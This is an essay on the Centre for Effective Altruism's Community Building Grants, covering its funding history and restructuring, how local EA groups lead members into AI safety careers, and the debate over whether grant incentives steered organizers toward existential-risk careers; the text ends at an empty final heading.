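# The Centre for Effective Altruism's Community Building Grants and the path into AI safety careers

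## What are Community Building Grants, and who receives them?

The Community Building Grants (CBG) programme pays people to run local effective altruism groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that also runs conferences and an online forum, started it in 2018. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and then act on the answer. Many of them meet in local groups, which include university student groups and city or national groups that often draw working professionals.

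Some members have gone on to jobs in AI safety, meaning research and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Others have started global health charities or gone into biosecurity policy. On the programme's page, the Centre for Effective Altruism says the aim is to build communities of people who use "critical reasoning and evidence" to increase their impact, and mentions no particular cause.

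### Why CEA began paying organizers

Until 2018, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and similar organizations had mostly helped new groups get started or given a little support to each of many groups. CEA's launch post, *Announcing Effective Altruism Community Building Grants* (2018), proposed instead to pick a small number of promising groups and help them move from volunteers to full-time, paid organizers. Grants would range from $5,000 to $100,000. By default, a full-time organizer would get $35,000 for a year's living costs, plus $10,000 for the group's expenses.

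The case for concentrating the money was that a few large, established groups seemed to produce far more value than the average one. CEA had previously considered paying organizers but held back, partly because the movement was small and groups struggled to attract enough regular attendees. The people best suited to lead a group also had the best alternatives, and CEA did not know enough about the value of groups to advise them to give those up. Another concern was that a grant might shut out a better group later, because the first stable group in a place tends to remain the only one and a salary strengthens its hold.

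By 2018 the movement had grown, some groups had impressed CEA's staff, and money had become easier to find than talent. CEA had also come to think that groups were especially good at helping members form valuable plans for the future, which is why careers mattered in the programme. These reasons do little to address the worry about entrenchment. CEA's main safeguard was to present the grants as an experiment, meant partly to find out whether organizers should continue full time.

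CEA chose organizers by asking whether it would be "excited to replicate these people 10x or 100x". It judged groups more by how deeply their core members were engaged than by attendance or membership numbers. First-round assessors scored each applicant on ability and skills, on understanding of and engagement with EA and community building, and, where applicable, on the group's future potential. The three scores had equal weight, and assessors used the total to inform the decision, not to determine it.

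In that first round, CEA made 22 offers worth $623,000. Eighteen were to pay individuals to work on their groups, and four were for general expenses or specific projects. CEA had expected to give considerably less, but the applicants were better than it had foreseen, and it had lowered its estimate of the risk of indirect harm.

In November 2018 CEA described one possible vision for the next few years, though it said that strong predictions were difficult. The equivalent of 50 full-time people might be building local communities, with full-time organizers in most of about 15 major universities and cities in Europe and North America. Over 100 people a year might enter high-priority positions from groups with a full-time coordinator.

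The next year brought less expansion than that. In an appendix to its 2019 review, the Centre for Effective Altruism reported $874,962 in grants:

| Type of grant, 2019 | Amount | Groups or projects |
|---|---|---|
| New | $229,270 | 11 |
| Renewed | $625,067 | 10 |
| Exit (for groups CEA stopped funding) | $20,625 | 5 |

Renewals took 71% of the money, and evaluating them used much of the programme's capacity. CEA concluded that its early rounds had been too large, and it raised the bar for new grants in October 2019. It also admitted that it had not published the impact evaluation it had promised for that August.

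### Where the first organizers were

In late 2019, an anonymous writer on the EA Forum calculated that European groups had received 89.5% of the funded staffing, North American groups 9.6% and Australian groups 0.8%. Geneva (15.3%) and Oxford (12.2%) each had more than all the non-European groups combined. The writer blamed limited publicity and grantmakers' reliance on people they already knew, and told readers to assume that some of the writer's own funding applications had failed.

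Europe already had a large share of the movement. A survey from the same year found that about half of all local groups were there, along with 57% of the members whom organizers considered highly engaged. A proportionate share would therefore have been more than half, but well below nine tenths.

Joan Gass, then CEA's managing director, replied that CEA had accepted 80% of applications from the UK, 60% from the rest of Europe, 50% from the San Francisco Bay Area, 80% from elsewhere in the United States and 65 to 70% from the rest of the world. National groups, which ask for more staff, were also more common in Europe.

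These figures make it hard to argue that assessors favoured European applications, but they don't explain why so many more Europeans applied. Gass acknowledged that CEA's networks had probably influenced the first batch. She also reported that 70% of the applicants who had previously dealt with Harri Besceli, the programme's lead, were successful, against 50% of the others. She suggested that people who had talked to him first had a better idea of whether they were a good fit. The programme's early grants went mostly to European groups, and Besceli said that CEA did not have a good understanding of the pattern.

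### How university groups left the programme

At first CBG funded both university groups and city and national groups. In May 2021 its 16 grantees included the university groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard and Stanford, as well as groups in London, New York, Norway and the Netherlands. That month CEA narrowed the programme to 16 cities and countries and 17 "focus universities". It chose nearly all the cities and countries because they already had many highly engaged members, and the universities mainly for their record of producing influential graduates. Groups elsewhere could apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund, a separate fund for community projects.

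CEA then turned its grants for focus universities into a Campus Specialist programme, which it closed in April 2022. In *CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming*, the head of CEA's groups team explained that the team had tried to serve three kinds of group leader at once, and had served focus universities less well than new student groups or city and national groups. In a January 2022 CEA survey, full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford rated CEA's support 4.2 out of 7 on average, and other organizations' support 5.1. CEA had split its own services into finer categories, which may have lowered its average. The head of the groups team stressed that the change concerned the source of funding and was not a judgment on the value of student groups.

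Open Philanthropy, a large funder renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, took over the funding. Its University Organizer Fellowship, run by a team working on global catastrophic risks, paid organizers at any university. It covered groups focused on EA, rationality or longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The Infrastructure Fund, which was short of staff, later stopped funding most university groups too and referred them to Open Philanthropy or CEA, as it announced in *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding*.

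Funding for EA student groups moved again at the end of 2024. In *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group*, Open Philanthropy announced that it was passing these groups back to CEA, where a university groups team separate from CBG would support them. Open Philanthropy kept the student groups focused on AI safety but stopped paying stipends to their undergraduate organizers. It later closed its university programme and handed the funding of most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, an AI safety field-building organization.

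| Period | City and national groups | Leading university EA groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to mid-2021 | CBG | CBG |
| Mid-2021 to April 2022 | CBG in key locations, Infrastructure Fund elsewhere | CBG, then CEA's Campus Specialist programme |
| April 2022 to end of 2024 | CBG for its grantees | Mainly Open Philanthropy |
| From 2025 | CBG for its grantees | CEA's university groups team, outside CBG |

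Who funded a group, and when, affects how to interpret the evidence on careers. If a student joined the Oxford group in 2019 and ended up in AI safety, that is evidence about a group funded by a Community Building Grant. If the student joined in 2023, it is evidence about student groups funded by Open Philanthropy, and if they joined in 2015, they did so before the grant programme existed.

What holds for students may not hold for members of city groups, many of whom would have to leave an established career, whereas a student only has to choose a first job. CEA did report in April 2022 that, by its internal analysis, EA Israel had an impact comparable to EA Oxford's. That is encouraging for national groups, but CEA described EA Israel as one of its strongest, so the comparison is weak evidence about the typical national group.

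### The programme at its larger size

Once it no longer included universities, CBG grew as a programme for cities and countries. The best public figures for its size come from a job advertisement of 10 April 2024, *CEA is hiring a Community Building Grants Associate (apply by 28 April)* (Naomi N, 2024). It put the budget at over $2.5 million a year, which paid for more than 20 full-time equivalents in 14 locations, including New York, Washington DC, London, the Netherlands, Australia and India.

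If both totals are close to their stated minimums, each full-time post cost around $125,000 a year, including the groups' other spending. The default grant in 2018 was $45,000. The number of full-time staff was still less than half of the 50 CEA had imagined in 2018, although that vision included universities.

CEA still planned to grow at this point. The person it was hiring would develop a programme to help start new groups in promising places, though CEA warned in the advertisement that this part of the job might change.

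### The 2026 restructuring

Two years later CEA reversed direction. On 26 March 2026, Naomi N (2026) announced in *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* that CEA's groups team would give up the programme. EA Funds, the grantmaking body that includes the Infrastructure Fund and became part of CEA in 2025, would take over evaluating grants. The future head of the Infrastructure Fund would most likely manage them, with CBG's money from Coefficient Giving kept separate from the fund's own.

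Most of the other help for grantees was ending. CEA stopped holding regular check-ins and producing new resources for them, and grantees took over the coordination calls and the Slack workspace. Independent organizers were planning a broader event to replace the retreat.

The main reason was that CEA had decided to concentrate on work it could repeat in many places, as it does with its EAGx conferences, which follow a standard model. It had tried to draft a similar playbook for city and national groups, but the best groups did quite different things, and a group's success depended heavily on who led it. CEA had also found that "the large majority" of the programme's impact came through the grants, so it expected to keep most of the value while freeing a small team from the programme's other work. That expectation depends on the finding about impact, but the announcement gives no figures for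 it.

Naomi N acknowledged that some grantees who had asked for more guidance would now get less. Groups might also find it harder to recruit and keep good organizers, and CEA expected some harm here but did not know how much. Organizers would probably lose touch with one another. They would also have less contact with the people who decide on their funding, so good ideas might go unfunded and refusals might come as a surprise, which had already happened to some groups.

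A commenter called pete wondered whether measurability bias, the tendency to undervalue what is hard to count, was at work. In pete's experience, encouragement and accountability are crucial to group leaders, and the best leaders provide them for their own members even though this does not scale. I think this is a serious objection, because a funder that counts outcomes may well credit an organizer's salary and overlook the phone call that kept the organizer from quitting.

 

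Grantees had valued the support. Their net promoter score, a measure of satisfaction that runs from -100 to 100, rose from +28 to +65 in the months before April 2022, while CEA was increasing its support. The score doesn't measure impact, however, and pete conceded not knowing what else CEA's staff would do with the time.

Eleven groups hold grants for 2026, according to Naomi N. Six are European national groups, in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The other five are the national groups of Australia and Israel, the city groups in New York and Washington DC, and AI Safety India, the only grantee with a single cause in its name. Europe's majority is much smaller than in 2019, although the 2019 figure counted staff rather than groups. London had a grant in 2024 but does not have one for 2026.

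CEA evaluates only renewals for the eleven funded groups, and the announcement in March kept the portfolio closed to new ones. Other city and national groups can ask CEA for operating expenses or apply to the Infrastructure Fund. According to Besceli's *Marginal funding at EAIF*, the fund granted $375,700 to EA groups in 2024, about 15% of what CBG was spending each year. The old worry about entrenchment applies to the whole portfolio, because a strong new group in an unfunded city has to compete for this smaller pool of money no matter how it compares with the eleven.

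The transfer to EA Funds appears to be unfinished. The EA Forum's *EA Community Building Grants* entry, which Dane Valerie last edited on 4 September 2026, describes CEA as beginning the transfer that year, and none of the announcements listed there reports that it is complete. CEA had planned the transfer for later in 2026 and expected to settle the long-term structure at the end of the year or the beginning of 2027. It first had to find a head for the Infrastructure Fund, a job that also covers CBG according to CEA's listing, *Head of the EA Infrastructure Fund*. Applications were due to close in the spring, but *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* later listed the job with a deadline of 11 August 2026.

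## How does a local group lead a member into AI safety work?

EA Netherlands is one of the eleven groups with a grant for 2026, and its staff publish enough figures to show roughly where people drop out. Two co-directors, each working four days a week, support about 750 active members and 16 local groups. Most members are working professionals, and CEA's programmes provide most of its funding.

A member who took every step toward AI safety would come across EA, join an introductory reading group and then one on AI safety, and talk about careers with an organizer. They would then get advice from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that grew out of EA, join a training programme or fellowship, and finally get a job. *EA Netherlands* (Herbert and mariekedev, 2026) tells six anonymised stories about members, and none includes every step.

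### First contact and the introductory course

Most people who apply to the Dutch introductory course now find it through Instagram. Instagram accounted for almost none of the applications in early 2024 and for 57 to 73% by mid-2025, after the group hired a marketing agency. Others find the course through events. One marketing professional went to one of the group's rationality workshops, signed up for the course and became interested in AI safety. Within months she had helped revive an AI safety group in Amsterdam, which she now co-directs.

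In an introductory course, small groups discuss readings with a facilitator. AI is one of several topics, alongside global poverty and animal welfare. The organizers advertise the course, choose the readings and find facilitators.

Completions of the Dutch course rose from 36 in 2024 to 87 in 2025, but applications rose faster. About 39 of every 100 applicants finished in 2024, compared with between 22 and 31 in 2025. The 2025 figure is a range because Herbert and mariekedev say both that applications tripled and that they ran at about 100 a quarter. Some applicants never started the course, so dropout among participants was lower than these figures suggest. Almost nobody dropped out of the best cohorts of 2024, while attendance varied more in the larger cohorts of 2025.

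More people stop after the course. The co-directors estimate that, besides the 750 active members, about 130 people are changing careers, organizing or making significant pledges. About 86 have high-impact jobs or make substantial donations. These figures cover every cause, so the number working in AI safety is presumably much smaller. The co-directors think newcomers have too few in-person activities to join, since the course is mostly online and the only regular meeting place is a shared office in Amsterdam. For 2026, they planned to try an in-person course there and to hold community events just as courses finish.

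### The AI safety course

MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, an eight-week student reading group in spring 2026, is one example of the next step. Participants start with self-paced material on machine learning, then discuss what drives AI progress and how soon AI might match human abilities in all areas. Next they study outer alignment (specifying the goal that developers intend) and inner alignment (getting a trained system to adopt that goal). The course also covers the ways AI could cause serious harm, technical safety methods and AI policy. Participants meet weekly in small sections led by teaching assistants and have no work between meetings.

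Groups at Dutch universities had been running an AI Safety Fundamentals course for some time by November 2023, when HenningB and Herbert (2023), in *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum*, collected their numbers:

| City | Completed the course | Attended hackathons |
|---|---|---|
| Delft | 48 | 55 |
| Groningen | 40 | 7 |
| Utrecht | 35 | 0 |
| Amsterdam | 20 | 6 |
| Tilburg | 19 | 6 |
| Total | 162 | 74 |

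The city figures make it clear that the post's total of "162 completed local cohorts" is a count of people, not separate courses. The hackathons were short events where teams tried out a research project, and anyone who went to two of them may be counted twice.

Local AI safety groups, many of them staffed only by volunteers, ran these courses, so the 162 completions are not a result of EA Netherlands' paid staff time. The national group helped by incubating at least one local AI safety group. Its co-director, James Herbert, also co-wrote the post about the forum that brought the university groups together with advocacy organizations such as PauseAI.

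The forum's members agreed that the courses were popular but that there were too few practical projects, senior mentors and jobs for people who had finished them. They planned to try three follow-up activities, such as a mentorship programme, by the middle of 2024. After the second meeting it was clear that nobody had time for the working groups this required, and the organizers expected the forum only to share information from then on.

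More recent figures count different things, so they can't show whether the 162 has grown. In 2025 EA Netherlands ran three AI safety co-working days that drew 44 attendees, only 9% of whom were new to EA. Utrecht's AI safety group, SAIN Utrecht, now offers separate courses on fundamentals, governance and technical safety. A Dutch Network for AI Safety also launched at BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam*, which EA Netherlands co-hosted and 37 people signed up for.

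Small groups can also share the work of running a course through AI Safety Collab, a project of the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), which handles applications, scheduling and facilitator training centrally. The local organizer advertises the course, looks for facilitators and keeps in touch with the most interested participants afterwards. The summer 2025 course lasted eight weeks, with an optional four-week project. *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer* reported a 63% completion rate for earlier rounds. By December the rate for recent cohorts was 54%, according to *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (ENAIS, Lili and Dennis, 2025). The winter course that followed had an orientation week and only four weeks of discussion.

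### The career conversation and 80,000 Hours

After the course, *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer* asks organizers to have a one-to-one conversation with each engaged participant. The Centre for Effective Altruism expects something similar of the organizers it pays. Its *What is it like working on a community building grant?* lists researching high-impact careers in the area and recommending particular members for jobs among their possible tasks. Many organizers have referred members to 80,000 Hours for help beyond their own knowledge.

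The referred member fills out an application, which takes about ten minutes. Successful applicants get a free video call with an advisor, who helps them compare options, suggests next steps and can introduce them to experts and hiring managers. The advisor sometimes stays in touch afterwards.

Many applicants don't get an advising call. 80,000 Hours says in *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career* that it screens applications with an automated system based on over 20,000 applications that staff reviewed by hand and over 6,000 advising calls. If those two figures cover the same period, fewer than a third of applications led to a call. The system can decide without human review when 80,000 Hours is highly confident that its staff would agree.

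Anyone can use 80,000 Hours' AI career advisor without applying. According to *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)*, users can also add their details to a database that 80,000 Hours searches on behalf of hiring managers, including for jobs that are not public.

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work (80000_Hours and Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). According to the statement on its own site, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours, 2025), the older articles stay up, but the organization will do "little to no investigation" of careers unrelated to AI. The job board still lists such jobs but sets a higher bar for including them.

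80,000 Hours' advising changed less than its articles did. The organization had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, and its advisors already gave priority to people interested in it. Even so, a university organizer who had treated advising as the "go to" referral for members, whatever their interests, asked in *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80K advising* whether to stop recommending it to everyone. A member set on animal welfare might now get a less useful conversation, or a rejection.

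The head of the advising team replied that advisors would still talk to people considering any of the organization's top problems, including animal welfare, but would apply a higher bar to those not mainly interested in AI. The head added that the application was still worth ten minutes for anyone who could take a rejection, and that they had been rejected themselves while organizing a university group. Another commenter said they would refer only members who were leaning toward AI or might suit it, and would tell them plainly what to expect.

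It seems better for an organizer with a mixed group to refer members according to their interests. The 2026 selection criteria favour people who hope to reduce risks from AI and are open to the possibility of rapid AI progress. 80,000 Hours points members with other interests to Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good. Organizers now have to know more about where to send people, and CEA has ended most of its non-financial help for grantees.

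### Fellowships and jobs

Some training programmes treat time in a local group as preparation. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps for about 20 people at a time, looks for applicants who have taken a first step. According to *This summer, four more ML4Good bootcamps are coming to Europe!*, that could be finishing a university course or attending a local university group's events. On the policy side, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs a three-month, full-time fellowship, which had a record 74 participants in 2025, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*.

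Research fellowships in AI safety often accept only 1 to 5% of applicants, so a local group can help many members get as far as applying and see nearly all of them rejected. An organizer can do little about this except help with applications and give people a reason to stay involved and apply again.

Two of the Dutch stories end in AI safety jobs. A mathematics graduate became interested in AI safety through the Dutch EA community, completed technical training and found an internship through a WhatsApp group connected to EA Netherlands' network. He was later hired as a researcher, and has said he probably wouldn't have made the change without the community and its office. A computer science graduate volunteered with a local AI safety group, then heard a former member talk about EU AI governance at a national retreat. She won a place on a policy fellowship, which led to a research job at a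 European policy organization. Herbert and mariekedev chose the stories to show a range and don't present them as representative.

### Offices, contracts and new organizations

The office the mathematician mentioned has eight desks and gets 36 to 39 different visitors a month. Stan van Wingerden, a co-founder of the AI safety research organization Timaeus, says the office played a major part in starting his collaboration with the other founders. He met one of them, Jesse Hoogland, at an EA conference in London, and the office gave them somewhere to work together when Hoogland came to Amsterdam. The conference and the office's other funders therefore deserve some of the credit too. In the latest grant period, EA Netherlands paid about €6,000, half the office's cost, and an Infrastructure Fund grant and tenants' fees covered the rest.

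National groups can also solve a legal problem for researchers who have a personal grant to cover their salary but no employer to provide a contract and run payroll. EA Sweden supported six people in one year by formally employing them or by receiving and managing grants on their behalf. One of them, Stefan Schubert, studies philosophy and psychology, so this help is not limited to AI safety.

Some organizations began in EA groups. Aithos, which does AI safety research, came out of EA Netherlands' 2024 retreat. In Geneva, a policy working group that EA Switzerland supported from 2017 to 2019 became the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, according to its co-founder Konrad Seifert. Geneva had the largest share of CBG staffing in late 2019, so grant money may well have helped.

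Pivotal Research, which runs a research fellowship in London, has a looser connection with CBG. It began as the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI), the idea of a former director of EA Switzerland, and the EA Forum's *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)* describes it as a project of EA Switzerland. EA Switzerland has a CBG grant for 2026, but that doesn't establish that CBG paid for CHERI. The funding on record for CHERI's summer fellowship is $286,500 from Open Philanthropy. *Announcing the Pivotal Research Fellowship* names Naomi Nederlof as CHERI's former director, and by April 2024 she was managing CBG.

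BlueDot Impact, which runs large online courses on AI safety and governance, grew out of EA Cambridge. In *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*, Bernardi, one of its three founders, recalls that another founder had developed prototype courses on several global problems and needed someone to take on the one about AI. The courses began as reading groups at the university in 2021. EA Cambridge was receiving a Community Building Grant in May of that year, but it is not clear whether any of the money went to the courses. The team set up a separate organization in 2022 to work on the courses full time, as *Announcing BlueDot Impact* explains.

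### Should groups run their own courses?

BlueDot's success created a problem for people who wanted to do what its founders had done. In 2025 a European organizer complained that experienced people, including grantmakers, kept responding to proposals for local AI safety courses by asking, "Why not just send people to BlueDot?"

The organizer's first argument was that BlueDot rejected many applicants. As of March 2025, it accepted 47% of applicants to its governance course, 28% for alignment and 27% for the economics of transformative AI. Only the five-day introduction had a higher acceptance rate, at 60 to 70%. The organizer thought some of the rejected applicants looked promising, and a BlueDot staff member admitted to thinking the same. Other people missed a deadline and had to wait months. Running a course also trains the people who run it, and a local group can introduce its graduates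 to one another and help them find work nearby.

Even so, the organizer thought most people should still go to BlueDot unless a local group could serve them well. For example, a student group shouldn't put one experienced professional in a class of undergraduates.

Dewi Erwan, BlueDot's chief executive, largely agreed. He wrote that BlueDot was a team of six doing something narrow, and that a good rival would push it to improve. One researcher disagreed, arguing that AI safety, apart from governance, isn't a local problem and that people should fill gaps in the field instead of copying an existing organization in a new city. Another commenter guessed that BlueDot had a higher bar and a lower cost per participant, in which case local groups would have to speed up careers much more to be as cost-effective.

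Cost doesn't clearly favour BlueDot, though. AI Safety Collab had taught about 400 people with volunteers, and its only expense was a Zoom subscription. Nobody in the exchange had a rigorous comparison of results. A commenter who had organized local groups and taught for BlueDot expected the answer to vary by city, and thought groups in places such as London, Brussels and Washington were the most likely to compete. That fits the arguments better than a general rule, since local contacts are most useful where employers are nearby.

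BlueDot has since grown to a staff of 20, trained more than 10,000 people and raised $71 million, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*. Most people start with its *AGI Strategy*, a free 25-hour online course that takes either five days or five weeks. Participants read and write for three hours before each two-hour discussion in a group of about eight. BlueDot also offers courses on technical safety, governance and biosecurity, a 30-hour project with weekly mentoring, and grants for career changes.

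BlueDot Impact warns in *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* that it rejects more than half of the applicants to its AGI Strategy course. It looks for people who are already taking action. BlueDot also reports that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months of a course, but because admission is so selective, some of them would probably have found those jobs anyway.

The case for a local course is therefore still strong for beginners, because BlueDot is likely to reject them or direct them to its two-hour self-paced introduction. Groups don't have to write their own material. The governance track of AI Safety Collab's summer 2025 course used BlueDot's curriculum. *Course Intake Form* invites applications to an in-person version of AGI Strategy, with the same preparation and a two-hour meeting each week for five weeks.

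## Did the grants push organizers toward existential risk?

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) judged its first grantees mainly by the careers their members went into. Its list of approved careers leaned toward reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. An organizer who wanted another year's salary therefore had a reason to steer members toward those careers. There appears to be no public data on the advice organizers gave, so it is hard to tell how many did this.

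### The careers that counted in 2018

In its November 2018 update on the programme, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) said it would measure success in the first year by counting the members who applied for internships or graduate programmes in priority areas and reached at least the interview stage. After that, it would count the members who went on to work in those areas. CEA based its list of qualifying roles on 80,000 Hours' priority paths, the careers that organization recommended most highly, and added some others. It kept the list fairly short because it thought adding roles later would cause fewer problems than removing them.

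Interviews come early, often well before a job does. But counting them gives organizers a reason to encourage applications even when the position doesn't suit the member. CEA warned that organizers might push people to apply for unsuitable positions, or try large-scale outreach that could do harm. It said they might neglect good habits of reasoning and help for other groups, because neither would count. CEA also worried that the money would give organizers a reason to believe the career advice and "not question it too closely".

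CEA's remedy was to give credit afterwards for good outcomes that weren't on the list, and to require every grantee to represent EA well. CEA admitted this might not be enough. An organizer planning the year ahead can't know which unlisted outcomes CEA will later credit, so the listed careers are still the safer choice.

A commenter whom CEA addressed as Michael objected to the whole approach. Michael described the priority paths as basically work on existential risk, jobs at EA organizations, and earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate). A member who left an unrelated job to work on global poverty, animal welfare, mental health or climate change would apparently not count, yet 54% of respondents to the latest EA survey had put one of those four causes first. Michael concluded that CEA valued a career change only if it focused on the far future, and feared that this could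 split the movement.

That conclusion goes further than Michael's description of the list, since people can earn to give for any cause. The 54% does suggest that an organizer could be in an awkward position. If a funded group resembled the survey's respondents, about half of its members would have preferred causes that the main measure seemed to leave out. This doesn't prove that CEA chose the wrong careers, because a majority can be mistaken about what does the most good.

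CEA replied that it had never meant to count only the priority paths. Its first list included every organization funded by Open Philanthropy or by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, but Open Philanthropy had since funded so many that this standard seemed too generous. CEA now planned to count anyone working for an organization on 80,000 Hours' job board, which included global poverty and animal welfare organizations, and to consider other cases one by one. The new plan answered much of the objection about causes, but 80,000 Hours would still decide which employers were on the board.

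Another commenter pointed out that the measure seemed to assume most members were young. CEA agreed that younger people were more likely to change careers, but said some of the qualifying organizations also had senior management jobs. The answer mattered more to city groups than to student groups.

### Besceli's second thoughts

Harri Besceli managed the programme from 2018 to 2021 and now thinks that CEA evaluated groups in the wrong way. In *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA*, Besceli (2026) recalls that decisions about further funding rested mainly on case studies of members who had landed potentially impactful roles. Organizers often gave members one-to-one career advice, and Besceli expects they found it very hard to stay open about what a member should do when that choice could affect the group's next grant. He says he would be wary of sending students to a university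 careers counsellor whose job depended on the students choosing particular careers.

Besceli's account is good evidence that the incentive existed, because he ran the system and is criticizing his own decisions. It is weaker evidence about what organizers did, and he says the effect is difficult to determine. The incentive favoured any career CEA recognized as highly impactful. How much it favoured existential risk in particular depended on which case studies impressed CEA, and Besceli doesn't break them down by cause.

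The head of CEA's growth work replied in the comments but did not discuss the case studies, arguing instead that asking how to do the most good helps nobody unless people act on the answer, and that CEA needs metrics to see whether that happens. They conceded that every metric has downsides and can distort behaviour, and invited people to send evidence that CEA was harming the community's health.

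Tristan Katz, a commenter who lives in Switzerland, disagreed with Besceli more strongly. Katz said that organizers there still ask newcomers to compare causes for themselves, and present EA's usual answers only as options. EA Switzerland is one of the 2026 grantees, which makes this a rare first-hand report from a country with a funded group, though it comes from one supporter. Katz also saw nothing wrong with guiding people into AI safety, and compared it to a science teacher encouraging students to become climate scientists. But Besceli was worried about pay, and science teachers aren't usually paid according to how many of their students become climate scientists.

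One commenter suggested copying the Quakers, who pay administrators to do the paperwork while volunteers lead. Another liked the idea because paid organizers may end up doing whatever gets their grant renewed. Relying on volunteer leaders would remove most of this conflict of interest, but CEA had created the programme so that good volunteer organizers could be paid for their work.

### The dispute of June 2023

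Linda Linsefors, who works in AI safety, made a more specific complaint on 18 June 2023, two years after Besceli left the programme. She wrote that a CEA-funded organizer had told her that renewal depended on scoring well for the number of people directed toward longtermist careers. Linsefors thought this would be bad if true, even though it would favour her own field. She was commenting on Joey's *Effective altruism organizations should avoid using “polarizing techniques”* (2023), which argued that groups should not drive newcomers away by pushing a favourite cause too hard.

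Rob Gledhill, then head of CEA's groups team, replied the next day. He said that CEA and its funders did care about career changes, but that CEA also valued new institutions, partnerships, work with public bodies, and groups that made people feel welcome. He answered the allegation of longtermist pressure by pointing to his recent post in favour of a principles-first approach, CEA's policy of promoting EA's general principles without committing to a single cause.

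Gledhill's denial did not quite address what Linsefors had reported, because CEA could value many things and still refuse to renew the grant of a group that sent too few people into longtermist careers. A commenter called Miri had heard similar complaints from several people, including organizers, and wondered whether there had been a miscommunication. Miri asked how CEA would compare one person joining a charity recommended by GiveWell with one joining a leading AI charity.

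Gledhill replied that CEA usually valued direct work above donations unless the donations were large, and that impact varied a great deal within any type of career. He didn't say how CEA would compare the two people. When Miri pressed him, he said that CEA had no fixed exchange rate between jobs and made a yes-or-no decision on each grant, often using qualitative judgment. He said CEA wanted to be more open about the rules of thumb behind these decisions, and added that creating healthy intellectual scenes was an important aim of the grants. His answers leave open whether CEA informally preferred longtermist careers.

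The claim is second-hand and anonymous, and Miri's support for it is no easier to check. Still, an organizer who believed that the grant depended on longtermist careers would have had the same reason to steer people toward those careers whether or not the belief was true.

Jason, another commenter, was more troubled by the lack of disclosure. He imagined talking to a general military recruiter who didn't disclose that he could earn promotion only by signing people up for the Navy. He thought members could reasonably expect an organizer to favour EA careers in general, but should be told if only one kind counted.

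Gledhill (2023) gave organizers public advice in *Why EA Community building*, written on 14 June mainly with city and national groups in mind. He urged them to be open early on that many people's best guess at the most important problem was AI safety, while remembering that it didn't suit everyone and that the guess might be wrong. He also noted that an EA group gained less by attracting people a nearby AI safety group was already trying to reach.

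Milena Canzler asked in the comments why anyone would keep funding EA in general if the money was mainly meant to draw people into AI safety. Gledhill answered that people with no interest in AI safety could still make the world substantially better. He stood by his view that groups should openly call AI safety an important cause and spend less time arguing that it wasn't strange.

### Where the money came from

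Canzler had reason to ask about the money, because Open Philanthropy paid for CEA's work with groups out of a budget for reducing global catastrophic risks, which include severe pandemics and dangerous AI. The grants below all fall within that area, according to Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support and Community-Building Grants (2019)*, a later Open Philanthropy list, and two notices from its partner foundation, Good Ventures: *Centre for Effective Altruism — Groups Team Support (EVF)* (2023) and *Centre for Effective Altruism — Groups Team Support (EVF, 2024)* (2024).

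| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | General support and community-building grants | $1,755,921 |
| October 2023 | CEA's groups team | $710,042 |
| May 2024 | General support for CEA | $23,153,562 |
| September 2024 | CEA's groups team | $322,536 |

Only the 2019 grant's title mentions community-building grants. That grant was about twice what CEA awarded through the programme that year, but Open Philanthropy did not publish how much of it was for general support. The two grants to the groups team could also pay for work outside the programme. None of the published descriptions mentions a target for careers in AI safety.

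CEA's stated policy was broader than its main funder's purpose. Robinson (2024), in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*, wrote as CEA's new chief executive that EA was bigger than any one cause. He wanted CEA to promote four principles:

- helping more people matters more than helping fewer (scope sensitivity);
- people should try to find the truth instead of defending their own ideas (scout mindset);
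- help should go to those who need it most, however distant or unfamiliar they are (impartiality);
- limited time and money force people to choose (recognition of tradeoffs).

Robinson acknowledged that most of CEA's money came from Open Philanthropy's catastrophic risk team, and he thought it would probably be wrong to spend that money on a conference purely about animal welfare. He said CEA also had to show progress on metrics its funders cared about to get more funding. He hoped to find a wider range of funders.

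When CEA had to choose between causes, it had given AI safety the most attention, and Robinson expected that to continue. Existential risk took up 64% of the cause-specific content on the main stages of the 2023 EA Global conferences, against 21% for global health and development and 15% for animal welfare. A third of all main-stage content wasn't about any particular cause. CEA's introductory course was more balanced. Its first three weeks used examples from global health and animal welfare, and the next three covered longtermism, AI and the idea that this could be the most important century.

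Robinson also rejected the kind of argument Michael had made from the EA survey in 2018. He did not think CEA should copy the community's priorities, partly because some members had thought harder about them than others. But he was also uneasy about deferring to leading figures. If CEA used their views to justify more emphasis on existential risk, it might invite more people who worked on existential risk to the next leaders' meeting, and then hear the same view again.

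These statements show pressure on CEA, but they don't show whether CEA passed it on to funded organizers as a condition of renewal. The main evidence on that after 2021 is still what Linsefors and Miri had heard.

### Separate groups for AI safety

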